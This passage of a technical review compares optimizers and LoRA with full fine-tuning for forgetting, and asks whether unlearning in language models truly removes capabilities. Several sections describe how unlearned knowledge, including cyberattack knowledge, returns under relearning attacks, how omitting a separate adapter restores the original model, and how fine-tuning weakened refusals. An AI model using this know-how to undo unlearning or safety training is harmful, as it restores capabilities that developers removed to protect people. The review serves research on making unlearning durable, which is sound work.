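Kang and Lee proposed keeping the second moment across tasks to reduce forgetting. A weight with a large second moment had large gradients on earlier tasks, which suggests that those tasks depend on it. Dividing by that second moment shortens the weight's steps on the next task.

Simply leaving Adam's second moment in place has a weakness. If the current task doesn't use some weight, its gradients are near zero and its second moment fades, so the protection fades too. Continual Adam, Kang and Lee's method, therefore stores a separate average over all earlier tasks and combines it with the current one:

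v′ₜ = (t v̂ₜ + c v_c) / (t + c)

Here t is the number of steps taken on the current task, v̂ₜ is that task's second moment, c is the number of steps taken on all earlier tasks, and v_c is their average second moment. Adam's denominator uses v′ₜ in place of v̂ₜ. The method clears the first moment at the start of each task. It also multiplies the learning rate by 1 − 0.9ᵗ, so the first step is a tenth of its usual length and the steps reach nearly full length within a few dozen updates.

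The researchers tested the parts separately on 1,000 artificial regression problems with the same solution but different inputs. The table gives the final average error across all the problems, so lower is better.

| What Adam kept from earlier tasks | Normal early steps | Shortened early steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.19 | 0.65 |
| Second moment | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Second moment, averaged over tasks | 0.14 | 0.10 |
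| Both moments | 29.80 | 1.77 |

In Kang and Lee's experiments, keeping Adam's second moment reduced the error by more than 90% when early steps had their normal length. Keeping both moments led to a much larger error than keeping neither. Kang and Lee suggest that old momentum pushes the weights in directions that suited the previous task. Ruscio and colleagues found that inherited momentum did almost no harm, but they switched tasks only once and then trained for 128 steps. Many of Kang and Lee's 1,000 tasks were small, so momentum from one task could still be strong when the next began.

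The benefit also depended on how similar the tasks were. When the correct solution drifted from one problem to the next, the error was 23.5 with no optimizer state kept and 17.8 with the second moment kept. Shortening the early steps alone reduced it to 18.2, so most of the gain came from avoiding large first steps.

On real data, Kang and Lee trained BERT, an early language model, to work out which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Each of 20,399 words was a separate task. With a fresh optimizer for every word, accuracy on a word had fallen by the end of training by an average of 26.0 points from its best level. With Continual Adam, it fell by 5.5 points, and final accuracy was 78.8% instead of 61.6%. Training on all the words at once gave 83.7%. The gain was smaller on 1,000 image tasks, where forgetting fell from 8.6 points to 6.2. There was no clear gain on five language tasks that had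 little in common.

The large gain on word meanings is partly a result of the experiment's design. An optimizer that restarts for every word takes an oversized first step each time, whereas fine-tuning a model once involves only one such step. Many words also had only a few examples, so early steps made up more of the training than in ordinary fine-tuning. The experiments on real data changed the second moment and the early step length together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

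### What kept state could do to unlearning

Protecting the weights that earlier training relied on helps preserve earlier abilities, but when the aim is to remove an ability, it could leave the underlying mechanism in place and change other weights instead. For example, the two-weight network described earlier starts with a store of 5 and a gate of 1, and training lowers its output to 0. During earlier training near those values, the gate's gradients were five times as large as the store's, so the square root of the gate's second moment is also five times as large.

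If Adam's second moment stays fixed at these old values and momentum is off, the gate's advantage over the store shrinks by a factor of five. With very small steps, w₁² − 5w₂² stays at 20, so training ends with the gate at 0 and the store at √20, or about 4.47. Sign descent, the stand-in for a fresh Adam, leaves the store at 4. Relearning by gradient flow would start 25% faster from √20 than from 4, because its initial speed is proportional to the square of the store. In this network, keeping the old state masks the capability more completely than starting with a fresh Adam, but a large model has many more ways to lower an output, and its gradients could favour different weights.

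None of these studies tested reused optimizer state in safety training or unlearning. Outside researchers often could not, because the optimizer state may not be available for models with public weights, as Ibrahim and colleagues note. Without it, they have to start Adam afresh, and the first step moves nearly every trainable weight by the full learning rate. A developer with the original training state could unlearn one model with the saved second moment and another with a fresh Adam state, but would need to match the two on forgetting and general ability before comparing how quickly they relearn.

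## Fine-tuning with a different optimizer from pretraining

Outside developers who start a fresh optimizer can use a different kind from the one used in pretraining. Most open models were pretrained with Adam or AdamW, but developers used Muon to pretrain Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V4, so a switch in either direction is now possible. In May 2026, two research teams reported experiments in which they pretrained models with each optimizer and then fine-tuned every model with both. In both sets of experiments, models did better when fine-tuned with the same optimizer used to pretrain them.

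### Learning and forgetting in GPT-2 and Llama 2

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* pretrained two copies of GPT-2 small (about 123 million parameters) on 8 billion tokens of web text, one with AdamW and the other with Muon. It then fine-tuned both on mathematics problems, code and instructions, trying four or five learning rates for each optimizer. It measured the loss on the new data and on web text several times in every run. The best results for each optimizer form its learning-forgetting tradeoff, or frontier.

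In all six combinations of pretrained model and dataset, the pretraining optimizer gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Models fine-tuned with SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot significantly more for the same amount of learning. In the film-review experiments of Ruscio and colleagues, models fine-tuned with SGD forgot less on average than those fine-tuned with Adam, but the averages did not compare runs at equal new-task loss. The GPT-2 experiments also used a different version of SGD, which rescaled each layer's step to a fixed size.

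Muon's poor results on the AdamW model do not mean that it is a weak optimizer. Before fine-tuning, the GPT-2 pretrained with Muon had a lower loss than the AdamW one on web text (2.974 against 3.010) and a much lower loss on the mathematics problems (3.200 against 3.510). When the researchers used the same optimizer for pretraining and fine-tuning, Muon kept a clear advantage on instructions and a slight one on code, but ended slightly behind AdamW on mathematics despite its lower starting loss.

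The team repeated half of the experiment on Llama 2 7B, which Meta had pretrained with AdamW. After one pass through the mathematics problems, full fine-tuning with AdamW had a better frontier than Muon, SGD or LoRA. The team could not repeat the other half because no open model of a suitable size had been pretrained with Muon.

### The mismatch in perplexity

Qu and colleagues pretrained two 561-million-parameter models on about 11 billion tokens of educational web text, one with Muon and one with Adam. They fine-tuned both on WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles. The table gives perplexity on held-out WikiText-2 articles, averaged over three seeds, with the best learning rate in brackets. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

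| Fine-tuning | Pretrained with Muon | Pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, Muon | 14.38 (0.9) | 15.13 (0.5) |
| All weights, Adam | 14.84 (0.009) | 14.95 (0.03) |
| LoRA, Muon | 14.44 (0.9) | 15.23 (0.7) |
| LoRA, Adam | 14.72 (0.1) | 15.18 (0.3) |

When all weights were trainable, switching optimizers raised perplexity by 3.2% in the Muon-pretrained model and by 1.2% in the Adam-pretrained one. These numbers measure how well the models learned the new text, not how much they forgot from pretraining.

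The best learning rate was also lower when the optimizer changed between pretraining and fine-tuning. For Adam, it was 0.03 on the model pretrained with Adam and 0.009 on the one pretrained with Muon. For Muon, it fell from 0.9 to 0.5, and the true drop may be larger because 0.9 was the highest rate in the search. Qu and colleagues conclude that a mismatched model tolerates strong updates less well because those updates disrupt what it learned in pretraining.

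If that is right, restricting the updates, as LoRA does, should help. With LoRA, the gap between the two optimizers shrank by 39% in the Muon-pretrained model and by 78% in the Adam-pretrained one. The 78% figure comes from rounded ratios to the perplexity before fine-tuning, and the perplexities in the table give 72%.

The gap shrank for different reasons in the two models. In the Muon-pretrained model, LoRA improved results with the mismatched optimizer by 0.12 and worsened results with the matched one by 0.06, so it did relieve the mismatch. In the Adam-pretrained model, LoRA worsened results with both optimizers, and the gap shrank because the matched optimizer, Adam, lost 0.23 while the mismatched one, Muon, lost 0.10.

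### Forgetting in Llama 2

Qu and colleagues measured forgetting in Llama 2 7B, again covering the switch from Adam in pretraining to Muon in fine-tuning but not the reverse. They fine-tuned the model on math problems and tested it on five benchmarks of common sense and general knowledge.

| Fine-tuning | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 63.5 |
| All weights, Adam | 61.7 | 56.8 |
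| All weights, Muon | 57.4 | 55.4 |
| LoRA, Adam | 59.6 | 57.7 |
| LoRA, Muon | 59.6 | 56.9 |

In full fine-tuning, the model learned less mathematics and lost more general ability with Muon than with Adam, so extra learning doesn't explain the extra forgetting. The difference in forgetting was modest, though. General ability fell by 8.1 points with Muon and 6.7 with Adam. These figures leave out two benchmarks on which scores improved, so the actual overall decline was smaller.

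Muon moved the weights 2.4 times as far as Adam, which could explain its greater forgetting without any optimizer mismatch, but two results count against distance as the whole explanation. With LoRA, Muon moved the weights only 0.83 times as far as Adam and still forgot slightly more. The frontiers for the same model in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* cover a range of learning rates, so they include Muon runs with smaller steps.

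LoRA protected less against the optimizer mismatch as its rank rose. On mathematics, Muon matched or beat Adam at low and moderate ranks but fell behind at high ranks, where LoRA can change the weights almost as freely as full fine-tuning. On code, where the mismatch had a milder effect to begin with, the two optimizers performed similarly at every rank.

### Why the two optimizers leave different weights

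Qu and colleagues prove two theorems about a very small problem. A matrix W has to turn a single input x into a target y, and training starts from W = 0 with the loss ½‖Wx − y‖². Infinitely many matrices fit. If the steps shrink towards zero but their sum grows without limit, the two methods end at

sign descent: W = y sign(x)ᵀ / ‖x‖₁

Muon: W = y xᵀ / ‖x‖₂²

Here ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in x, and ‖x‖₂ is its ordinary length. Sign descent stands in for Adam, and this version of Muon has no momentum and equalizes the singular values exactly. Among all the matrices that fit, sign descent finds one that minimizes the largest entry, while Muon finds one that minimizes the largest singular value.

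Take x = (3, 1) and y = (2, 4). The formulas give

| | First row of W | Second row of W | Largest entry | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign descent | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Muon | 0.6, 0.2 | 1.2, 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.41 |

Both matrices fit, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 both equal 2, and the second rows both give 4. Sign descent starts at W = 0, where every entry of the gradient is negative, so it raises all four weights together. With steps of 0.1, the first row reaches its target after 5 steps and stops, and the second after 10. Muon's gradient is always a multiple of yxᵀ, so W grows only in that direction. Ordinary gradient descent would reach the same matrix as Muon here, because the gradient from one example has only one nonzero singular value and there are no others for Muon to equalize.

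The theorems explain why the weights differ, but not why keeping the same optimizer should reduce forgetting. Suppose fine-tuning adds a new input z, for which the existing weights W give an output that is off by r. Sign descent corrects this by adding r sign(z)ᵀ/‖z‖₁ to W, and Muon by adding r zᵀ/‖z‖₂². If the old input x is (3, 1) and z is (1, 3), the output for x shifts by r under sign descent and by 0.6r under Muon. If z is (3, −1) instead, it shifts by 0.5r under sign descent and by 0.8r under Muon. Which optimizer shifts the old output less depends on the two inputs, not on which optimizer produced the old weights.

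### Activations and curvature

In a deep network, a layer's inputs change during pretraining because pretraining also shapes the earlier layers that produce them. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* bases its explanation on this.

The weights of the two GPT-2 models differed much as the theorems suggest. The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares, so four equal singular values give 4, while 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.03. The average stable rank of the linear layers was 65.75 after AdamW and 114.72 after Muon, so Muon had spread the weights' strength over more directions.

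The choice of optimizer also affected the activations. When an update changes a layer's weights by ΔW, the change in the layer's output depends on ΔW and the input x. An Adam-like update limits the largest entry of ΔW, so no single output can change by more than that entry times ‖x‖₁. A Muon update limits the largest singular value of ΔW, which gives a bound that contains ‖x‖₂ instead. The researchers argue that training therefore tends to keep ‖x‖₁ small with Adam-like optimizers and ‖x‖₂ small with Muon. A small ‖x‖₁ favours inputs with a few large entries. For example, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have the same length, but ‖x‖₁ is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. Layer inputs were indeed sparser in models trained with AdamW, and with the other optimizers the team tried whose bound contains ‖x‖₁.

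The link to forgetting comes from the quadratic formula used earlier for the rise in the old loss. With several simplifications, the formula for one layer becomes

forgetting ∝ ½ E‖ΔW x‖²

where E is the average over pretraining text. Fine-tuning forgets little if its changes barely affect the layer's output on that text. From this, the researchers prove that an optimizer matched to the pretrained activations comes within a constant factor of the least possible forgetting for a given amount of learning.

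The theorem is weaker than the experiments. A constant factor could hide the whole difference between two optimizers. The proof also assumes that pretraining makes the activations fit the optimizer's measure almost perfectly, which the team concedes may be a strong assumption. As stated, the theorem compares the matched optimizer only with a class of optimizers that includes Muon but not Adam. It therefore covers fine-tuning an Adam-pretrained model with Muon, but not fine-tuning a Muon-pretrained model with Adam, which showed the larger gap in Qu and colleagues' perplexities. Measuring ‖ΔWx‖ on pretraining text after each kind of fine-tuning would test the explanation directly.

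### Sharpness-aware Muon

If a mismatched optimizer does its damage by moving weights in sharply curved directions, flattening the loss might help. *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues, October 2026) combines Muon with a form of SAM. Its main method, SOMA, uses the previous step's gradient to choose SAM's shift in the weights, so it avoids computing a second gradient and takes about 3% longer than Muon. A slower version, FP-SOMA, computes a fresh gradient for the shift.

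The experiment continued training the released weights of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M on web text for up to 15 rounds of about 26 million tokens. It then fine-tuned the models on code, mathematics, music and chat for 64 steps and compared the rise in web-text loss at the same fine-tuning loss. Neither model was pretrained from scratch with Muon, so the experiment does not show how sharpness-aware fine-tuning affects a Muon-pretrained model.

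| Fine-tuning optimizer | GPT-2 small | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.162 | 0.283 |
| Muon | 0.265 | 0.596 |
| SOMA | 0.253 | 0.590 |
| FP-SOMA | 0.221 | 0.591 |

Fine-tuning with Muon caused 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW in GPT-2 and 2.1 times as much in Pythia. In GPT-2, FP-SOMA removed about two fifths of Muon's excess forgetting, with nearly all of the reduction on code. Neither method made a real difference in Pythia. Flattening the loss during this short stretch of training did not make up for the mismatch between optimizers.

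The paper is inconsistent about where the runs began. According to the text, every run started from the same AdamW model, but the tables describe models pretrained with each optimizer, and the losses before fine-tuning differ (3.515 for Muon and 3.528 for AdamW in Pythia). If the tables are right, the Muon runs had some further pretraining with Muon before fine-tuning and still forgot more than the AdamW runs.

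### Why more forgetting is not removal

There is only poor evidence that a developer can remove a capability by fine-tuning with a mismatched optimizer. All three papers measure loss or accuracy, and none retrains a model on what it forgot. Ruscio and colleagues found that a large rise in loss on the old task can come mostly from a model no longer giving its old answers, even though it can still tell them apart. The extra forgetting after switching optimizers could be of this kind.

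The damage is also untargeted. Full fine-tuning with Muon lowered Llama 2's scores on all five of the other benchmarks, and each score ended lower than it did with Adam. In unlearning, such damage would reduce performance on the retain set as well as the forget set. A developer would then have to stop earlier or lower the learning rate, which could leave more of the unwanted capability in place.

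Muon might still make unlearning harder to reverse, because it moves the weights about equally in strong and weak directions. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* suggests that changes in the minor directions of a model's activations are harder to undo. Comparing Adam and Muon on the same unlearning task, with forgetting and general ability matched, would show whether Muon slows relearning.

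There is also reason to expect worse results from Muon. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained an image classifier on handwritten digits with an added bright pixel whose position gave away the label. SGD relied on the digit's shape for much of training, whereas Muon began to use the pixel early. (When the pixel was bright enough, Muon relied on it less than SGD did.) The GPT-2 researchers found something similar when they trained models on text with the words shuffled in about half the passages. The model trained with Muon could recite the next eight tokens of a shuffled passage 12.2% of the time, compared with 7.0% for AdamW, but it did worse on intact text, at 44.8% against 49.8%. Because Muon can learn superficial cues and exact wording so readily, it might produce a suppressor that depends on the phrasing of the fine-tuning examples, which a differently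 worded request could then bypass.

The mismatch matters more clearly for someone running a relearning test. Glarou and Jaggi found that AdamW retrained Muon-pretrained models more slowly than Muon did. Judging by Qu and colleagues' results, the best learning rate may also be several times lower after a switch. A tester who retrains a Muon-pretrained model with Adam, at a learning rate that suits Adam-pretrained models, could mistake slow relearning caused by these settings for a sign of thorough unlearning.

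### How much ordinary post-training forgets

Experiments like these fine-tune a model, often a small one, on one narrow dataset, and may exaggerate forgetting in the models people use. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared nearly 30 publicly released models with the versions they were trained from, on about 100 sets of questions. They list ten earlier papers on forgetting and class seven as reporting high forgetting, but they found far less in widely used post-training pipelines.

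They counted forgetting question by question, because an average can hide it. A model that forgets one president and learns another has the same score as before. Their measure is the share of questions that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards, minus the share that lucky guesses would produce:

(1 − a₁)/(k − 1) × (1 − a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies before and after, and k is the number of options. With four options and an accuracy of 70% both times, guessing alone would turn 3% of the questions from right to wrong. The correction assumes that the two guesses are independent. A model that repeats its old guesses would flip less often, and the measure would then understate what it forgot.

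By this measure, instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, which the team defines as up to about 20% of questions. The largest losses were in questions about culture and general knowledge. Training base models to reason step by step caused similar losses but larger gains, especially in mathematics and logic. Light reasoning training of models that already followed instructions caused little forgetting and little improvement. Forgetting was consistently high in the OpenCodeReasoner models, which were trained on narrow data. Larger models generally forgot less.

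The study did not vary the optimizer, so it cannot show whether a mismatch would still matter in a full pipeline. It does suggest that ordinary post-training, which is not designed to remove anything, leaves most pretrained knowledge usable. Some of the measured losses probably reflect how the models answered rather than what they knew. Models trained on code sometimes put the answer to a factual question inside a program, and one refused to answer with a letter when the options were numbers. Harmon and colleagues warn that their measure may count knowledge as lost when the model still has it but the test fails to draw it out.

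## LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

In one of the models that Qu and colleagues tested, LoRA reduced the effect of switching optimizers, probably because it limits how the weights can change. The same limit is the basis for an older, broader claim that LoRA makes a model forget less than full fine-tuning does. Less forgetting would help a developer who wants to preserve a model's abilities. For unlearning, it matters how much the model forgets, how precisely the forgetting is confined to the intended material, and how well it lasts under further training. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another, and most comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning have measured only how much a model forgets.

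### The 2024 comparison

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on code and on mathematics. For each subject, some runs used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, and others used about 100 million tokens of questions and answers, repeated up to 16 times. They trained LoRA adapters (the matrices B and A that LoRA adds to the original weights) of ranks 16, 64 and 256. They measured learning with GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They measured forgetting with the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, on which guessing would score about 33%.

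| Training data | New task: full / LoRA | General ability: full / LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3 / 22.4 | 54.5 / 61.7 |
| Code, questions and answers | 49.7 / 49.8 | 41.4 / 50.9 |
| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3 / 20.3 | 61.3 / 61.6 |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 64.2 / 63.4 | 55.9 / 56.7 |

The LoRA scores are for rank 256, except the 50.9, which is for rank 64. The new-task scores are the best each method reached, and the general scores do not always come from the same point in training.

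LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning when trained on code, but only slightly less when trained on mathematics. It also needed a high rank to match full fine-tuning on the new task. After four passes through the code questions, the rank-16 model scored 35.8 and the rank-64 model 41.7, while the rank-256 model matched full fine-tuning.

Biderman and colleagues also plotted learning against forgetting, to allow for differences in how much the two methods learned. LoRA seemed to offer the better tradeoff for code, while full fine-tuning seemed better for mathematics. The paper's title, "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less", is therefore broader than its results.

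### New directions in the weights

Full fine-tuning changed the weights by matrices whose rank was 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA adapter. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, examined what this difference does to the finished weights. They compared the singular vectors of each weight matrix (the perpendicular directions along which it acts) before and after fine-tuning. They call a singular vector yⱼ of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if

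maxᵢ cos(yⱼ, xᵢ) < ε

where the xᵢ are the singular vectors of the original matrix and ε is a chosen threshold. An intruder dimension is thus a direction that resembles none of the old ones. Such a direction can exist even though the old ones span the whole space, because a vector spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

The team checked the ten strongest directions in every matrix. Versions of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned with LoRA had intruder dimensions at ranks up to 256, but a rank-2,048 version had none. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had any. The difference may come from how many directions the weight change is spread over. A change with a Frobenius norm of 8 has a single singular value of 8 if its rank is one, but 64 singular values of 1 if it is spread evenly over 64 directions. If the original matrix has singular values of around 5,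 the concentrated change can become the strongest direction in the fine-tuned matrix, while the spread-out change only slightly adjusts the existing directions.

Intruder dimensions caused much of LoRA's forgetting. Shrinking their singular values after fine-tuning made the models significantly better at predicting pretraining text and only slightly worse at the new task. Since this edit involved no retraining, some of the forgetting must have been masking, where the intruder dimensions interfered with an ability that was still in the weights.

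In RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning on six classification tasks, even though both methods reached the same accuracy. But forgetting could vary widely with LoRA's learning rate and scaling factor, even between runs with nearly identical accuracy on the new task, and some runs forgot more than full fine-tuning did. In models trained on several tasks in turn, intruder dimensions accumulated and the LoRA models tended to forget more of the earlier tasks.

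### A wider search over learning rates

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* reached the opposite conclusion in 2026. It extended its search over learning rates to LoRA, at ranks from 4 to 128 in GPT-2 small and from 16 to 256 in Llama 2 7B. For every LoRA checkpoint (a saved version of the model), the search found a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. In GPT-2, higher LoRA ranks generally gave a better tradeoff between learning and forgetting.

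Both results can be true because the studies compared the methods differently. Biderman and colleagues also tried many learning rates, but they compared the methods using the rate at which each learned best. Suppose that at those rates full fine-tuning scores 64 on the new task and 56 on the old one, while LoRA scores 63 and 57, so LoRA has learned less and forgotten less. If full fine-tuning at a lower rate scores 63 and 58, it has learned as much as LoRA and forgotten less. When the 2026 team kept only the best-learning rate for each method, it reproduced the 2024 pattern.

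Matching LoRA and full fine-tuning on new-task accuracy, as in the RoBERTa experiments, only partly solves the problem, because several learning rates may give the same accuracy with different amounts of forgetting. Each method therefore needs a search among those rates for the one that causes the least forgetting.

The 2026 paper's conclusion is broader than its evidence. The paper lists LoRA learning rates only for the mathematics data, where Biderman and colleagues had already found that full fine-tuning offered the better tradeoff. It did not repeat the Llama 2 experiment on code, where LoRA had looked better. The result also depends on full fine-tuning using the pretraining optimizer, and LoRA may still help when it does not.

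Adding a penalty can also reduce forgetting in LoRA. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) estimates how sharply the loss on earlier material curves around the original weights, then penalizes weight changes in the directions where it curves most. Plain LoRA lost a substantial amount of earlier performance, and the penalty recovered roughly 4 percentage points of it. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting further, but the model then learned less or took longer to learn.

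### Unlearning with LoRA

LoRA is attractive for unlearning mainly because it needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. *LUNE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains an adapter only on false or contradictory answers, such as "The capital of France is Lyon". On four benchmarks, with seven-billion-parameter models, it reports unlearning about as effective as full fine-tuning with roughly a tenth of the computation. LoRA accounts for only part of that saving, because each training step still runs forwards and backwards through the whole model. The method also uses fewer examples and fewer passes through them.

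The loss is −log P(y⁻ | x), where x is the question and y⁻ is the false answer. The paper describes this as making y⁻ less probable, but minimizing the loss makes it more probable. The true answer becomes less likely because the false one displaces it, and the loss does not reward the model for losing the underlying fact. Deeb and Roger had already found that retraining brings back most pretrained facts after this kind of unlearning.

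Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, compared LoRA and full fine-tuning more directly. They tried to make Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts pictures as well as text, forget facts about 250 people, landmarks, films and other subjects that it could recognize by name and by picture. They used gradient ascent, DPO (with false answers preferred to true ones), NPO, and refusal training, which teaches the model to say that it doesn't know. They applied each method with both full fine-tuning and rank-32 LoRA. The table gives percent accuracy after unlearning on text alone.

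| Method | Forget set, subject named | Forget set, subject pictured | Retain set, subject named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.1 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| Gradient ascent, full | 55.1 | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gradient ascent, LoRA | 67.2 | 79.0 | 71.4 |
| DPO, full | 58.9 | 75.8 | 71.6 |
| DPO, LoRA | 68.5 | 79.6 | 77.1 |
| NPO, full | 49.8 | 71.0 | 67.4 |
| NPO, LoRA | 62.0 | 75.4 | 73.8 |
| Refusal training, full | 52.9 | 72.6 | 70.1 |
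| Refusal training, LoRA | 63.8 | 76.8 | 75.4 |

Adding unlearning with pictures brought the number of matched comparisons to 16. Full fine-tuning cut accuracy on the facts meant to be forgotten (the forget set) by 3.8 to 13.2 points more than LoRA did, and accuracy on related facts (the retain set) by 5.3 to 9.1 points more.

LoRA looks more precise when measured by the ratio of the drop on the forget set to the drop on the retain set. With NPO and named subjects, the model lost 2.7 points on the forget set for each point on the retain set under LoRA, and 2.4 under full fine-tuning. LoRA had the higher ratio in 15 of the 16 comparisons. But retain-set performance may fall faster as unlearning goes further, and unlearning had gone further in the fully fine-tuned models. The team selected one learning rate for each loss function and model instead of measuring the whole tradeoff between forgetting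 and retention, so full fine-tuning at a lower rate might have matched LoRA.

The choice of loss could matter more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. In the table, full fine-tuning with DPO forgot more than LoRA with gradient ascent and also retained slightly more. The researchers also credit LoRA with better general ability, but they report scores on ten general benchmarks only for the LoRA models, so those scores don't show whether LoRA did better than full fine-tuning.

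Both methods seem to have mostly masked the facts, because the model could still recall many of them when a question showed a picture of the subject instead of naming it. With NPO, full fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 35.3 points on questions that named the subject, but by only 11.6 points on questions with pictures. For LoRA, the drops were 23.1 and 7.2 points. Unlearning with pictures carried over better to questions in text, though still incompletely. The researchers did not retrain any of the models, so they did not test whether the facts would return faster after LoRA or after full fine-tuning.

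### Which changes relearning reverses

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* comes closer to the question of durability. The study ran the forget set through Llama 3.1 8B and used principal component analysis to sort the directions in its activations by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, followed by a long tail of minor ones. The researchers then unlearned knowledge useful for cyberattacks, retrained the model on four fifths of the forget set, and measured how far its activations had returned along each direction:

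recovery = ⟨h_u − h_r, v⟩ / ⟨h_u − h_o, v⟩

Here v is the direction, and h_o, h_u and h_r are the activations in the original, unlearned and retrained models. The angle brackets measure a change along v. If the activation along v was 10 originally, 2 after unlearning and 9 after retraining, recovery is 7/8.

Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change there but much less in the minor components. A simplified model of training predicts this pattern. In this model, T steps of retraining reverse a fraction of about 1 − exp(−cσ²T) of the change along a direction where the activations have variance σ², and the constant c is the same for all directions. By the time retraining has reversed 95% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The prediction assumes that unlearning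 and relearning change the model only slightly and that the retraining data have the same dominant components as the forget set.

The team repeated the measurements with LoRA at ranks 8, 16, 32 and 64, using gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and a loss that disrupts the outputs of the model's feedforward layers. At every rank, the dominant components again absorbed most of the change and recovered the most, so restricting the rank of the weight change did not move the unlearning into directions that are harder to reverse. For LoRA, the study reports only this pattern across directions, not how much accuracy on the forgotten questions came back, so LoRA and full fine-tuning could still differ in how quickly the knowledge returns.

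Changing the loss made more difference. The researchers removed the dominant components from the activations before computing the forget loss, so that unlearning had to act on the minor ones. They added this step to a method that already filtered common directions out of its gradients, and compared checkpoints that scored about 24% on the cyberattack questions after unlearning. Retraining raised the score on held-out questions to 38.9% without the extra step and 32.6% with it, compared with 57.6% before unlearning. On the biology questions, the scores after retraining were 29.6% without the step and 25.4% with it, the latter being about the level of guessing. Choosing different directions can therefore slow relearning, but the study did not compare against a model that had never been trained on the material, so it could not show whether the knowledge was gone.

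### Undoing damage by editing the weight change

If forgetting comes from particular parts of a weight change, deleting those parts might reverse it. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) did this to fully fine-tuned models without further training. Their method, DG-Hard, subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, sets the small singular values of the difference to zero, and adds the result back to the original weights. For a square matrix, the cutoff is about 2.86 times the median singular value, from a formula for separating a low-rank signal from random noise. The idea is that the large singular values carry the new task and the small ones are mostly noise accumulated during training.

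The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven tasks each and tested each of the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 points and 55 rose by at least 3. The table compares DG-Hard with averaging the original and fine-tuned weights, and with using rank-16 LoRA from the start. Each figure is a percentage of the corresponding change or new-task score under full fine-tuning.

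| Method | Damage undone or avoided | Side gains kept | New-task score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DG-Hard | 80.9 | 73.1 | 97.3 |
| Weight averaging | 76.3 | 55.8 | 97.5 |
| LoRA | 85.8 | 4.7 | 94.9 |

In the most extreme case, training Qwen on medical questions lowered its GSM8K score from 93.0% to 1.1%. DG-Hard reversed 87.6% of that drop, raising the score to about 82%. It also restored some of the refusals of harmful requests that fine-tuning had weakened. LoRA avoided most of the damage but also missed nearly all the side gains, much as the title of Biderman and colleagues' paper, "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less," suggests.

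Most of the damage was therefore not necessary for learning the new task, since deleting the small components reversed it and barely affected the new skill. But this repair is weaker evidence of masking than the result from Jain and colleagues, who revived a capability by zeroing neurons in the fine-tuned model alone. DG-Hard starts from the original weights, so it could restore information that fine-tuning had destroyed. Reverting the entire weight change would restore everything, whether fine-tuning had masked it or removed it. DG-Hard also poses no new threat to unlearned models, because anyone who has the original weights already has the unwanted capability.

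The DG-Hard results point to small components as the source of the damage, while Shuttleworth and colleagues attributed it to strong new directions. The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of fine-tuning. A rank-16 adapter changes a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix along at most 16 directions, so the median singular value of that change is zero and DG-Hard would delete nothing. LoRA leaves no broad tail of small changes to remove, so the harm it does must come from the few directions it adds.

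### Taking the adapter off

A LoRA adapter that stays separate from the model can only mask a capability. The model runs on the weights W₀ + BA, where W₀ is the original weights and BA is the adapter's update, so leaving out BA restores W₀ exactly, along with everything the original model could do. LUNE describes this as an advantage because it allows developers to undo an unlearning request or reuse the original model. That works for a company that runs the model on its own servers and controls which adapter is active. But if the company publishes the original weights with the adapter as a separate file, anyone can recover the capability by not loading the adapter.

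Developers can instead merge the adapter into the weights and publish only the sum. Someone without the original weights then has no BA to subtract. A low-rank change can also remove information. If a matrix has 5 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, a rank-one change can turn the 5 into 0, and the 5 cannot be recovered from the resulting matrix alone. But another adapter of the same rank, −BA, would always undo the merged change completely. Someone who retrains the model with LoRA, which worked well as a relearning method for Yoon and colleagues, may find an adapter that comes close. Relearning tests are therefore needed to measure how easily a merged LoRA change can be reversed.

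## Refusal and suppressed misbehaviour under later training

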